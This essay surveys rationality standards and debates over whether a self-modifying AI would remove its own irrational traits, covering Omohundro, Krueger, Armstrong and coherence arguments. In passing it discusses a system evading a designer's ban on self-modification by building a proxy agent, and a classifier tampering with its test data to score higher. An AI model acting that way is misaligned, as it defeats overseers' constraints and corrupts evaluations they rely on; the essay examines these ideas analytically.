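# Whether an advanced AI would reject irrationality by its own reasoning, and whether to build bounded rationality in

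## What counts as rational, irrational and bounded

In artificial intelligence and economics, a rational agent chooses the actions it can expect to serve its goals best. Researchers use the idea both as a design goal and as a standard for judging the systems they have built. No existing agent, human or machine, fully meets that standard. It is an open question what a very capable AI system would do about its own shortfalls if it could examine and change its workings.

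Suppose an agent can collect ten points today or twelve tomorrow. It always takes the ten, even though it would choose to wait if it could decide in advance how to act in all such cases. Its impatience is a disposition, a tendency to believe, prefer or act in a certain way across situations. Would a capable AI with this disposition remove it? And should designers build such dispositions into AI systems or keep them out?

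The answers to both questions depend on what "irrational" means, and the word has several meanings. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveys the field and finds no unified definition of a rational agent. An agent can pass one test of rationality while failing another, as the impatient agent does.

### Means, beliefs and ends

Instrumental rationality is choosing the means that best serve one's ends, whatever those ends are. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. Whether or not giving up is a good idea, it would be rational for them to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to do nothing. Raz's *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* discusses the idea that a person with evil ends who fails to take the means to them is irrational in the same way as a person with worthy ends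 who fails to do so. Way warns that it is hard to turn this into a rule, since nobody ought to take the means to a wicked end merely because they have that end.

Epistemic rationality is forming and revising beliefs as the evidence supports. A person can easily fail at this and still be instrumentally rational, which means choosing sensible means to their ends. For example, a shopper might believe, against all the evidence, that the shop closes at five, and so hurry to get there by four. Hurrying is sensible given that belief. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that AI researchers mostly assess what a system does, because behaviour is easier to observe than reasoning.

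Some philosophers have held that instrumental rationality is the whole of rationality in action. If they are right, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* explains, someone makes no mistake of reason in refusing to act morally if morality does not serve their ends. A wider view holds that final ends, the things an agent wants for their own sake, can also be irrational. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, many philosophers now reject the view that practical reasoning concerns only means. *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* describes one way in which reasoning could reach ends. An agent who learns what the objects of its desires really are may find that the desires are incompatible, and rationality then requires revising them. Defenders of the narrow view are not persuaded by such arguments. According to *Practical Rationality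 and the Limits of Instrumentalism*, examples of irrational desires simply appeal to intuitions that many people will not share.

On the narrow view, an AI that reasoned flawlessly could keep any final end, including one that every human finds pointless or horrible, whereas on the wide view its reasoning would rule out some ends.

### The expected utility axioms

Expected utility theory is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

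EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry with free hands has utility 10, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, and getting wet has utility 0. Taking the umbrella guarantees a utility of 5, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

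In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive the numbers from preferences alone, provided that the preferences obey four rules, or axioms. The rules apply to gambles, including those with only one possible outcome.

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or counts them equally good.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks P at least as high as Q, and Q at least as high as R, it ranks P at least as high as R.
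- Continuity: if Q falls between P and R in the ranking, there is some mixture of P and R, at the right odds, that the agent counts exactly as good as Q.
- Independence: if the agent prefers P to Q, it also prefers a coin flip between P and R to a coin flip between Q and R, and likewise at any other odds.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. One such function gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. That probability is the outcome's utility. Independence then lets one replace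 each outcome with its matching gamble, until every option reduces to a single chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst, and the agent prefers the larger chance.

In the umbrella case, a utility of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 means that the walker would trade a dry, encumbered walk for a 50% chance of the best outcome. Leaving the umbrella at home gives only a 40% chance, so this walker should take the umbrella. A second walker might rank the three outcomes in the same order but accept a one-in-three chance, and so should leave the umbrella at home. Utilities therefore show more than the order of preference, although their zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature.

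Preferences can break the rules without looking crazy. In the encyclopedia's example, Jane, an electrician, has never thought about whether she would rather be a singer or an astronaut. Her preferences are incomplete, meaning she neither ranks the two careers nor judges them equally good. If she judged them equally good, adding $100 to the singer's pay would make her prefer singing, and it does not. Independence fails in a famous case from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would take a certain $100 million over a gamble with a 10% chance of $500 million, an 89% chance of $100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people would take a 10% chance of $500 million over an 11% chance of $100 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $100 million removed from both sides, so under independence the preference should not flip. Whether such violations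 harm an agent is a separate question. The usual argument that they do relies on a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences.

The theorem establishes less than its reputation suggests. It places no limit on what the agent wants, so a person who would rather give to charity than eat lavish dinners can satisfy every axiom. It also doesn't show that an agent that satisfies them has a utility function inside it. An observer can represent the agent as an expected utility maximizer, but could also represent it in other ways. The axioms also concern preferences at a single time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* stresses that a person whose preferences today conflict with last week's has not thereby violated the axioms, since people change their minds. The impatient agent can therefore satisfy the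 axioms every day and still fail to meet its own standard for how it should choose over time.

### Four standards and a chess clock

Nothing so far has accounted for the time and computation an agent uses to think. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, distinguished standards of rationality by how they treat those resources. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi list four: perfect rationality, calculative rationality, bounded rationality and bounded optimality.

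A chess program running on a laptop has thirty seconds left for its move. A knight sacrifice would win by force, but working that out takes a search twelve moves deep.

If a sacrifice is the best move in a chess game, a perfectly rational agent plays it at once. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) defines this standard as f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E, U). Of all possible mappings from observations to actions, f_opt has the highest value in environment E under utility U. The formula leaves out the machine the agent runs on. Russell and Subramanian conclude in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that such agents do not exist outside trivial environments, because choosing takes computation, which takes time. Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced the term "bounded rationality", pointed out that exact calculation in chess would require evaluating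 more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

A calculatively rational program eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began to deliberate. It would also find the sacrifice, but on the laptop it runs out of time and loses. Russell and Subramanian remark that such a program may take 10^50 times too long.

Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits of time, information and computation, often using rules for finding an option that is good enough. Simon's main example of such a rule was satisficing, which means setting an aspiration level, going through the options, and stopping at the first one that meets it. For example, a chess program might accept any move that keeps it a pawn ahead after a four-move search. If a quiet rook move passes that test, the program plays it without checking the remaining moves. Machine-learning engineers do something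 similar when they maximize a classifier's accuracy while requiring only that its false-positive rate and running time stay within set thresholds.

An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program that does best in its environment among all the programs its hardware can run. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so one of them, or a small group of equals, must beat the rest. Bounded optimality maximizes over the programs this laptop can run, whereas perfect rationality maximizes over every conceivable mapping from inputs to actions. If any program that searched deeply enough to find the sacrifice would run out of time in most of its other games, then the bounded-optimal program misses the sacrifice, and missing it is not a flaw. Russell also holds that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system,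 and that one can only ask how best to configure the system for the problems it will face.

Lists of the four standards differ on the third. Russell and Subramanian put metalevel rationality there, which means optimizing the choice of what to compute. A metalevel-rational program would spend its thirty seconds on exactly the lines of play that lead it to the best move it can find in that time. But picking those lines is itself a computation, and often a harder one than picking the move. Satisficing avoids this regress, but an agent can satisfice with a badly set aspiration level, and in Russell and Subramanian's view Simon's work yielded no general recipe for designing a good agent.

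Bounds can also change which behaviour is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If unbounded players repeat the game for a known number of rounds, betrayal is the only equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists when each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

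Perfect rationality can still serve as a standard for judging choices, because such a standard can be quite different from a procedure for making them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to arithmetic. Peano's axioms determine which sums are correct, but we don't teach children to add by reading them the axioms.

### Errors, biases, limits and unusual preferences

People call all four of these irrational, but an argument that a capable agent will stop being irrational applies more strongly to some than to others.

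An error is a one-time mistake rather than a disposition the agent could remove. For example, a walker misreads a 6% chance of rain as 60% and carries an umbrella all day. Checking the forecast again would correct the misreading.

A bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard of rationality. For example, people overestimate the risk of flying each time they see television images of a plane crash. An agent that wants accurate estimates has its own reason to get rid of this trait, if it can detect it. However, Russell observes that many researchers now reinterpret supposed human mistakes as the output of a program well designed for limited hardware. A habit that is a bias by the standard of perfect rationality can therefore be acceptable by the standard of bounded optimality.

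Limited resources cause a different kind of shortfall. The statistician Leonard Savage imagined a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In that case, guessing is sensible. Faster or cheaper computation can remove this shortfall, but reflection cannot.

Some choices that look irrational may reflect unusual preferences. In a hypothetical game of Russian roulette, people will pay more to go from one bullet to none than from four bullets to three, although both reduce the chance of being shot by the same amount. One explanation is that they misjudge the probabilities, which would make this a bias. The decision theorist Peter Wakker describes an alternative in which they know the odds but prefer to act as if the odds were different, so they have no false belief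 to correct. An agent deciding whether to keep such a preference must consult its preferences, including that one.

An observer often can't tell from behaviour alone which of these applies. An agent that takes ten points today over twelve tomorrow may have misread the offer, may habitually overestimate the chance that the twelve will never arrive, may lack the memory to keep track of a delayed payment, or may simply care more about today. The agent in the opening case wishes it were otherwise, so even if it does care more about today, something in it objects to the impatience.

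### Self-modification and reflective stability

Self-modification is when an agent changes its own program or builds a successor to act in its place. A human who resolves to be more patient has to work against an unchanged brain, but a program with access to its own code could in principle delete its impatience. A trait is reflectively stable if an agent that has the trait, examines it and could remove it would keep it. The agent judges the trait by its own beliefs and preferences at the time, not by an outside critic's. If editing takes no resources and carries no risk, the impatience in the opening case is unstable, because the agent would rather be without it. An agent that cared more about today and was content to do so would leave its program alone. A stable trait can still be irrational, since an overconfident agent that checks its judgement by using that same judgement may find nothing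 wrong with it.

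## The argument that a self-improving agent removes its own irrationality

Steve Omohundro, a researcher in mathematics and machine learning, made the best-known case that a capable agent would remove its own irrational traits. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he claimed that self-improvement makes systems converge on one architecture, which he took from von Neumann's work on economics. He argued this more directly in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He thought the starting design hardly mattered. His talk on the website Self-Aware Systems (2007) lists neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem provers as possible starting points, and he expected all of them to become rational economic agents.

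Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The system has goals, and it takes the actions most likely to achieve them.
2. It can model its own workings and change them.
3. Irrational behaviour costs it resources and brings no compensating benefit, by its own values.
4. So it has an incentive to remove its irrational traits, as long as removing them is not too expensive.

If all four hold, the system keeps making repairs until it behaves roughly like an expected utility maximizer.

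### What each premise assumes

The first premise applies to many machines. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk, Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Its programmers need not have written the goal down, since it may be implicit in a complicated algorithm.

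The second premise requires Omohundro's self-improving system to have a model of its program, its programming language, its hardware and the logic it reasons with, as well as access to its source code. He thinks any sufficiently advanced goal-driven system will try to become like this, because a better algorithm improves its performance for the rest of its existence. A bad change could corrupt its goals for just as long, so he expects the system to study itself closely before it changes anything.

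Omohundro also doubts that designers could prevent this. If they gave the system a revulsion to changing its own code, he argues, it could build a second agent to do the forbidden computation, or add a layer of software on top of its code and edit that instead. But this treats the revulsion as an obstacle to the system's goals. If those goals include not changing, and not getting around the ban by proxy, evading the ban is a loss by the system's own values, and the argument gives it no reason to try.

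For the third premise, Omohundro relies on the expected utility theorem. As he reads it, an agent that does not act as if it were maximizing expected utility can lose resources for nothing, as an agent with circular preferences over three cities would burn fuel driving between them. The theorem requires that the agent can compare all possible outcomes. Omohundro finds this reasonable because the agent may face a choice between any two of them: "It has to make a choice!" But having to choose between two outcomes may not require ranking them. Jane has never ranked singing against being an astronaut. If someone offered her both jobs, she would also have to pick, but her choice wouldn't show that she had ranked them.

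The fourth premise includes a condition about the resources a change requires, and much of the argument depends on that condition. In a 2007 talk on the same theme, Omohundro says an agent must weigh the resources any change requires against the chance that it will turn out good or bad. Some changes easily pass this test. For example, he argues that storing preferences as a utility function takes few resources and rules out circular preferences altogether.

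Some agents might reason well and still keep an irrational trait, because repairing it would lose them more than the trait does. For example, suppose a trait loses an agent one point a day. Working out a repair uses computation worth 100 points, and the repair has a 1% chance of damaging the agent's goals, which would lose it 50,000 points. The expected loss from the repair is 100 + 0.01 × 50,000 = 600 points. If the agent expects to run for 1,000 days, it should make the repair, but if it expects to run for 300, it should keep the trait.

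### Why self-examination goes further than competition

Markets and natural selection also put irrational agents at a disadvantage. If a trader will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, others have an incentive to find that trader and offer the bets. If a species behaves irrationally, another species can evolve to take advantage of it. Omohundro accepts both mechanisms but thinks they act only on flaws that a competitor is already exploiting. Evolution therefore left humans quite rational in the situations our ancestors often met, but prone to systematic mistakes in new ones.

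A self-examining agent can inspect its own design, imagine how a competitor that doesn't exist yet might exploit it, and fix the weakness in advance. In the conference talk, Omohundro concludes that such an agent will consider "all possible vulnerabilities" and has an incentive to eliminate every irrationality in itself, if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

These two halves are in tension. A flaw might lose the agent a million points if anyone exploited it, but have only a one-in-a-billion chance of ever being exploited. The expected loss is then a thousandth of a point, so a repair that uses up one point isn't worth making. Finding the flaw also takes computation, and the agent has to decide how long to search before it knows what there is to find. Omohundro's contrast gives a reason to expect fewer exploitable flaws in a self-examining agent than in an evolved one, but not to expect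 none.

### Rationally shaped systems

Omohundro knew that no physical machine could reach the end point of his argument. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, writes out what the fully rational action would be. At each time step t, from 1 to N, the system receives a sensation S_t and then chooses an action A_t. It has a utility function U over whole sequences of sensations, and a prior probability distribution P, which gives the chance of each sequence of sensations if it takes a given sequence of actions. The rational action at time t is

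A_t^R = argmax over A_t of Σ U(S_1, …, S_N) × P(S_1, …, S_N given A_1, …, A_t, A_{t+1}^R, …, A_N^R)

where the sum runs over every possible sequence of sensations still to come. This is the expected utility rule from the umbrella example, applied to whole futures and on the assumption that the system will also act rationally at every later step.

For S possible sensations, A possible actions and N time steps, a straightforward calculation takes on the order of N·S^N·A^N operations. With ten of each, that comes to 10 × 10^10 × 10^10, or 10^21, which would take a computer doing a billion operations a second about 30,000 years. Adding an eleventh time step multiplies the work by 110, so faster hardware helps very little, and any real system has to approximate.

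Omohundro calls the best available approximation a rationally shaped system. A shaper, with its own utility function and beliefs, considers a class of machines with limited computation. Each machine has an internal state, a rule for updating that state when a sensation arrives, and a rule for choosing an action given the state. The shaper picks the pair of rules that gives the highest expected utility. This is close to Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, but it adds a shaper that makes the choice. Evolution shapes organisms in this sense, engineers shape AI systems, and a self-improving AI shapes its own successors.

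Omohundro then claims that the best design changes in a regular order as the machine gets more computation. With almost none, the machine can only repeat one action, which is still optimal in a corridor where the reward is always at the left end. With a little more, it can respond directly to what it senses, like an agent on a grid that steps towards a reward at the centre. Simple learning is the next stage, and it helps when a machine faces two levers with unknown payouts and should try both before settling on one. The later stages are, in order, memory of past episodes, deliberation with a model of the world, reasoning about one's own reasoning, self-improvement, and full rationality.

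This order identifies the best design at each level of resources, but it doesn't establish that a system at one level will move up to the next. The machine in the corridor, for instance, already does as well as any machine could, so it has nothing to correct. Omohundro notes that extra computation usually brings diminishing gains, and that a shaper should stop adding it once the next unit would use more resources than its benefit justifies. He uses this to explain why insects survive alongside large-brained mammals. To show that systems will move up, he needs the further claim that weaker systems will be driven to acquire resources and improve themselves, which relies again on the premises about goals and incentives.

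Omohundro's formula also assumes that the shaper is fully rational and so picks the best machine in the class. An AI that designs its own successor is a limited shaper. Omohundro remarks that an effective shaper can be simpler than the system it shapes, which may well be true, but a limited shaper can also pick the wrong successor.

### Where repeated self-modification ends up

A more abstract version of the argument doesn't rely on money pumps or exploitation. *Why will an AGI be rational?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with a very general ability to solve problems. It considers the space of all possible intelligent systems. An agent that modifies itself moves to a new point in this space, and its successors keep moving until the sequence reaches a fixed point, an agent that would make no further changes. If the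 sequence ends in a loop, the essay treats the whole loop as a single agent. It claims that most of these sequences end at fully rational agents.

The essay illustrates this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. One common formula divides the reward by one plus the delay in days. Ten points today are then worth 10 and twelve tomorrow are worth 6, so the agent takes the ten. But if the same choice is thirty days away, the ten points are worth 10/31, or 0.32, and the twelve are worth 12/32, or 0.38. The agent now prefers to wait for the twelve, and knows that it will change its mind once the thirty days have passed.

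The agent therefore has a reason to edit itself today. The natural edit freezes today's weights, so the successor divides every reward by one plus the number of days since the edit. For the first few days, the successor still takes the ten points. From the fifth day on, it waits for the twelve. It no longer reverses its plans. This matches the essay's prediction that such an agent would become more long-term minded over time.

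The essay acknowledges that not every sequence ends this way. An agent might, for example, have a strong irrational inclination never to modify its irrationalities. The essay sets such endpoints aside as "somewhat artificial and much less numerous than the others", but gives no count.

There are reasons to doubt that self-improving agents rarely stop while still irrational, since less contrived examples are easy to find. The overconfident agent and the contentedly impatient agent from the discussion of reflective stability both stay as they are, and so does any agent that loses less from a flaw than it would from repairing it. None of them needs a special aversion to change. If computation took fewer resources, the last of these agents might make the repair, and strong evidence might make the overconfident one less confident. The contentedly impatient agent has no reason to change at any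 level of capability, although some philosophers would deny that it is irrational.

The share of agents that end up rational depends on how many starting designs lead to each resting point, which the author calls its attraction zone, so counting the resting points also doesn't show how most agents would end up. If there were ninety-nine rational resting points and one irrational one, but nine out of ten starting designs led to the irrational one, most agents would end up irrational. The author expects to discard his own irrationalities within a few generations of self-improvement, and infers that most systems would do the same if his starting point isn't special. But it may be special, since he is a human who writes about rationality, and engineers don't choose their designs at random. He concedes that someone could start from a carefully selected system and build an AGI that keeps some irrationalities.

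The essay's readers also questioned what the agents are converging to. The essay calls a being more rational the more consistently its actions serve a single purpose. One reader pointed out that, by this definition, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would be more rational than one that also has the goal of keeping humans alive. The author said he was willing to give up the definition for a better one. Another reader observed that some biases are useful rules of thumb, and the author agreed that he should have written about an AGI correcting its biases rather than removing them.

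### The convergent rationality thesis

Omohundro's argument concerns systems that already pursue goals. David Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, asked whether AI systems in general tend to become more rational as they become more capable. He called the claim that they do the convergent rationality thesis. By "rational" he mostly meant consequentialist, that is, choosing actions for their effects on the world. In the discussion below the post, he gave a stronger version, in which unbounded increases in capability drive an unbounded increase in rationality. He also warned that nobody had yet formulated the thesis well enough to accept or reject it outright.

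His test case is a program that learns to classify data, such as photographs of cats and dogs. Suppose some photographs are so blurred that even the best possible classifier would get only 90% of the set right. A consequentialist that wanted a high score would tamper with the test by swapping in photographs of cats alone. In Krueger's experience as a machine-learning researcher, ordinary classifiers don't do this even when they can. The strong version of the thesis predicts that they would start if they had enough capacity and were under enough pressure to score well. When a reader asked for an example of a learner that could have tampered but didn't, Krueger cited unpublished work of his own and a similar experiment in a workshop paper, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

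Krueger suspects the strong version is false. In his working model, a machine-learning system becomes more intelligent as it gets more capacity, computing power and information, but not necessarily more rational. Rationality seems to him to be more or less a design choice, since engineers can give an agent a faulty model of its environment or a faulty way of reasoning. He thinks imperfectly rational agents will sometimes try to improve, but that self-improvement may never get past certain limits, much as repeatedly adding one never produces an infinite number.

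He takes one argument for the thesis seriously, and it doesn't involve self-modification. When a task is complex enough, the simplest program that does it well may be one that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Training would then tend to find such a program, which researchers call an inner optimizer, even if nobody set out to build an agent.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the thesis holds only to the extent that people build goal-directed agents. He generally accepted it for advanced agents but rejected the expected utility theorem as the reason. He argued that the theorem is empty in this setting because any behaviour maximizes some utility function, if the function is allowed to be strange enough. Shah expects goal-directed AI because people know of no other way to get AI systems to do what they want. He notes that they could still build systems without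 goals, such as Google Maps.

Krueger answered that an agent might pursue goals very competently and still have a serious restriction. His example is an AI that plans up to a million years ahead but no further, which may well have inconsistent preferences over time. Shah thought such a system sounded both rational and goal-directed, and by this point their disagreement was partly about terminology.

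Steve Byrnes, a third participant, imagined all possible systems of goals and inclinations as a landscape. He took the thesis to mean that this landscape has a basin with consequentialism at the bottom. He pictured a flat plain instead, where a system might drift but nothing pushes it in a particular direction. Another commenter then gave examples of agents that would delete a false belief or a bad decision rule when they built a successor. Byrnes accepted that an agent with a goal about the future state of the world should become increasingly rational in pursuing it, and should erase irrational habits that get in the way. He did not think this counted against his picture, because the agent's goal stays the same.

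Byrnes expects roughly what Omohundro expects from an AI that has a goal about the world and can modify itself. The remaining dispute is about how many AI systems have such a goal.

One commenter thought the exchange had overlooked the burden of proof. The commenter argued that if the thesis has even a 1% chance of being true, most of its consequences for strategy already follow, and any safety plan that depends on its being false needs quite strong arguments against it. The commenter accepted that a worry needs some grounds before anyone has to answer it, since nobody should have had to prove that atomic bombs would not turn into agents, but thought the worry about AI had such grounds because the intelligent things we know from nature are also fairly rational. Krueger largely agreed, but preferred to work on whatever reduces risk fastest, even if it falls short of high confidence. The burden-of-proof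 argument is about prudence and does not make the thesis more likely to be true.

### How the prediction looks when applied to humans

In *AI prediction case study 5*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh examined Omohundro's work as a forecast and split it into a weak claim and a strong one. They judge the weak claim nearly certain: an ordinary AI design could come to improve itself, become a utility maximizer and seek resources. The strong claim is that an ordinary design very likely would do so, and they find that it relies on hidden assumptions that Omohundro does not defend.

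Armstrong and colleagues use humans as a test. If an AI could have any motivation that a human can have, then Omohundro's reasoning ought to apply to humans as well. Yet humans are not expected utility maximizers. Financial traders perhaps come closest, and only at work. People don't often try to become more rational, and some try not to. The Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit made a person fitter to act for Satan. Others give up some mental ability for pleasure. Omohundro cited people's appetite for self-improvement as evidence for his argument, and in his conference talk he put the American-style self-help business at $8 billion a year. Armstrong and colleagues reply that people without this appetite must then be evidence against it.

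A reader of the case study objected that this misunderstands what the theory predicts. The reader argued that rationality is a means to other things, and someone who trades a little of it for pleasure is using a means to get an end. Pointing to such trades as counterexamples, the reader wrote, is like citing people's trips to Tahiti as evidence that they don't earn money in order to spend it.

The reply works for a drinker who knows the harms of drinking and accepts them. It works less well for people who never consider whether their habits serve their ends, even when changing them would be easy. But humans can't rewrite their own brains, so the second premise is mostly false of them. Their failure to self-improve is therefore weak evidence about a machine that could rewrite itself. The popularity of self-help is weak evidence too, since a person may buy a book to become rich or thin without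 caring whether their preferences are consistent.

Armstrong and colleagues also give four reasons why an agent might decline to become a utility maximizer even if it could.

- It could only approximate the ideal, so it would receive only part of the benefit.
- A utility maximizer sacrifices anything missing from its utility function for the smallest gain in what the function does include. An agent with a poor understanding of its own values might leave something out when it wrote them down, and lose it for good.
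- An agent that is exploitable in theory may lose little in practice. People buy overpriced extended warranties, but they do not generally fall for the same blatant trick over and over. A utility maximizer would find the small losses intolerable, and an agent that is not yet one need not agree.
- Agents in a group might all agree to give up some individual rationality to keep the group together.

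The danger of leaving something out is the most damaging of these objections because it relies on Omohundro's own premise that an agent will fear changes that might corrupt its goals. Translating many half-understood preferences into one explicit function looks like such a change. An agent could still fix an arithmetical bias without changing its values, so the objection applies much more to a complete conversion to expected utility maximization than to piecemeal repair. Armstrong and colleagues think the theory remains useful as a simplified model, as supply and demand curves are for economists.

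### Which premise each objection attacks

Shah's point about Google Maps challenges the premise that the system has goals, as does the wider argument that an artificial agent simply has whatever dispositions its training and environment gave it. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, challenges it differently, arguing that Omohundro's picture fits only machines that store their goals as explicit statements and calculate expected utility. He prefers a design in which many small elements adjust to one another and the system's motives are spread among them. He knew of no working general intelligence of the first type, and counted the roughly seven billion people alive as examples of the second. Yet he keeps the idea of self-correction, predicting that an AI with a contradiction in its design would notice it and modify itself to be safe.

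One objection to the premise that the system can model and change itself is that an agent must use its own flawed reasoning to look for the flaws. Another is that a complete self-examination may take more computation than the agent has available.

Critics of coherence arguments question whether inconsistent or incomplete preferences lead an agent to waste resources, and how large the losses would be. Other cases suggest that irrational traits can benefit an agent. In one that Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, an agent deters attackers by visibly adopting a preference for retaliating even at a loss to itself.

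An agent may also lack the incentive to make the repair. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, contends that self-improvement is less likely than most models assume. An agent may also worry that its values would be lost in translation. A myopic agent, which optimizes only its present decision or a short period and gives later effects no weight, lacks the incentive Omohundro describes, because that incentive comes from benefits that build up over the agent's whole future.

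## Whether inconsistency costs an agent enough to drive it out

Omohundro's argument works only if irrational traits make an agent lose something it values. In the conference talk on Self-Aware Systems, he treats a circular preference as the simplest weakness of this kind. Many AI researchers have since relied on coherence arguments, which hold that an agent whose preferences break certain consistency rules will accept trades that leave it worse off by its own standards. Even if that is right, the agent may seldom encounter such trades, or may have an easier remedy than rewriting its preferences.

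### A pump for circular preferences

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, illustrates the money pump with fruit. An agent prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples, and it prefers any fruit to none.

Suppose the agent has an apple and $1, and will pay one cent for any swap it prefers. A trader offers it a quince for the apple and a cent, then a pear for the quince and a cent, then an apple for the pear and a cent. The agent accepts all three offers and now has an apple and 97 cents. After 33 rounds it has an apple and one cent. If fruit costs 33 cents apiece, the agent could have bought three more pieces with the money it lost.

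These offers have to come from a trader, although Adam Bales (2023) notes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that ordinary events could sometimes take the trader's place. An agent that meets neither a trader nor such an unlucky run of events loses nothing by keeping its circular preferences.

This money pump also works only if the agent takes each offer as it comes. Suppose instead that the agent knows exactly three offers are coming and reasons backwards from the last. It would accept the third offer, because it prefers an apple to a pear. Accepting the second would therefore leave it with an apple, which it likes less than the quince it would already be holding, so it would refuse the second. Accepting the first would then leave it with a quince, which it prefers to its apple. So it pays one cent for a fruit it likes better and stops. Foresight doesn't protect every inconsistent agent, though.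 The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book of money pumps includes versions meant to work on agents that know every offer in advance.

Finally, the agent has to count the loss as a loss. Grace thinks the argument has a gap here, even though the requirement seems obvious.

### Whether the loss is a reason to become consistent

Each of the three swaps was an improvement by the fruit agent's preferences, but together they cost it three cents. The agent might conclude that something is wrong with its taste in fruit, or that losing three cents is fine because every swap was an improvement. Grace asks why the agent should change because of its preference for money and ignore its three preferences about fruit. She also asks whether an incoherent agent has any more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent.

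The fruit agent can try to settle this by comparing whole plans. It could keep the apple and $1, stop at the quince with 99 cents, stop at the pear with 98 cents, or go all the way round to the apple with 97 cents. It prefers each plan to the one before it, but it also prefers the first plan to the last, which yields the same fruit and less money. The agent can tell that going all the way round is worse than keeping the apple, but it can't use its preferences to decide which swap to refuse, because for every plan there is another it prefers.

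Editing its preferences has the same problem. Suppose the agent builds a successor that prefers apples to quinces and is otherwise the same. Nobody can money-pump the successor, because it ranks apples first, pears second and quinces last. But the successor would pay a cent to swap a quince for an apple, which the original agent considers the worse fruit. Bales counts this as a real drawback of making a successor consistent. Reversing either of the other two preferences has a similar drawback.

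Becoming less coherent still looks worse. If the agent gave itself a second set of circular preferences, among plums, figs and grapes, traders would have another way to take its money, and the change would satisfy none of its current preferences. This somewhat favours coherence, provided the agent gives weight to the direct comparison between an apple with $1 and an apple with 97 cents. An agent that judges only one swap at a time never makes that comparison. If it did, it could foresee the circle and refuse to complete it without changing its preferences. Grace's impression is that people become more coherent over time, but she would like to know why, so that the argument could extend to minds unlike ours.

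AI Impacts lists four conditions for a coherence argument to lead an agent to change itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if the conflict affects all its preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The prospect of loss must move the agent towards coherence, and the agent must be able to alter its own preferences. Omohundro's self-examining system is supposed to meet the first and last conditions. The second depends on the agent's surroundings, and the third on how it interprets the loss.

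### Options the agent has not ranked

Jane, the electrician who has never ranked singing against being an astronaut, is harder to money-pump. Suppose she has a singing contract with a $100 bonus, and someone offers to swap it for a job as an astronaut. She has no preference against the swap, so she might accept. Someone then offers her the singing contract without the bonus, and again she has no preference against swapping. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with the singing contract but loses a bonus she could have kept. This could happen even if she knew from the start what the offers would be.

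*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Sami Petersen, 2023) distinguishes forcing money pumps, in which the agent's preferences require each step, from non-forcing ones, in which they only permit it. Jane's case is non-forcing because she merely had no objection to her swaps, whereas the fruit agent wanted every swap it made.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that this difference undermines the usual coherence arguments. For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety had cited theorems to the effect that an agent is liable to choose a strategy worse than another available one unless it can be represented as an expected utility maximizer. Thornley went through the theorems they cited and concluded that none of them establishes this:

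- The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem links the axioms to a utility function. It has no bearing on whether an agent that breaks them loses anything.
- The Dutch book theorems do concern guaranteed losses, but they apply to an agent's degrees of belief and place no constraint on its preferences.
- The complete class theorem comes closest. A policy is undominated, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some, only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

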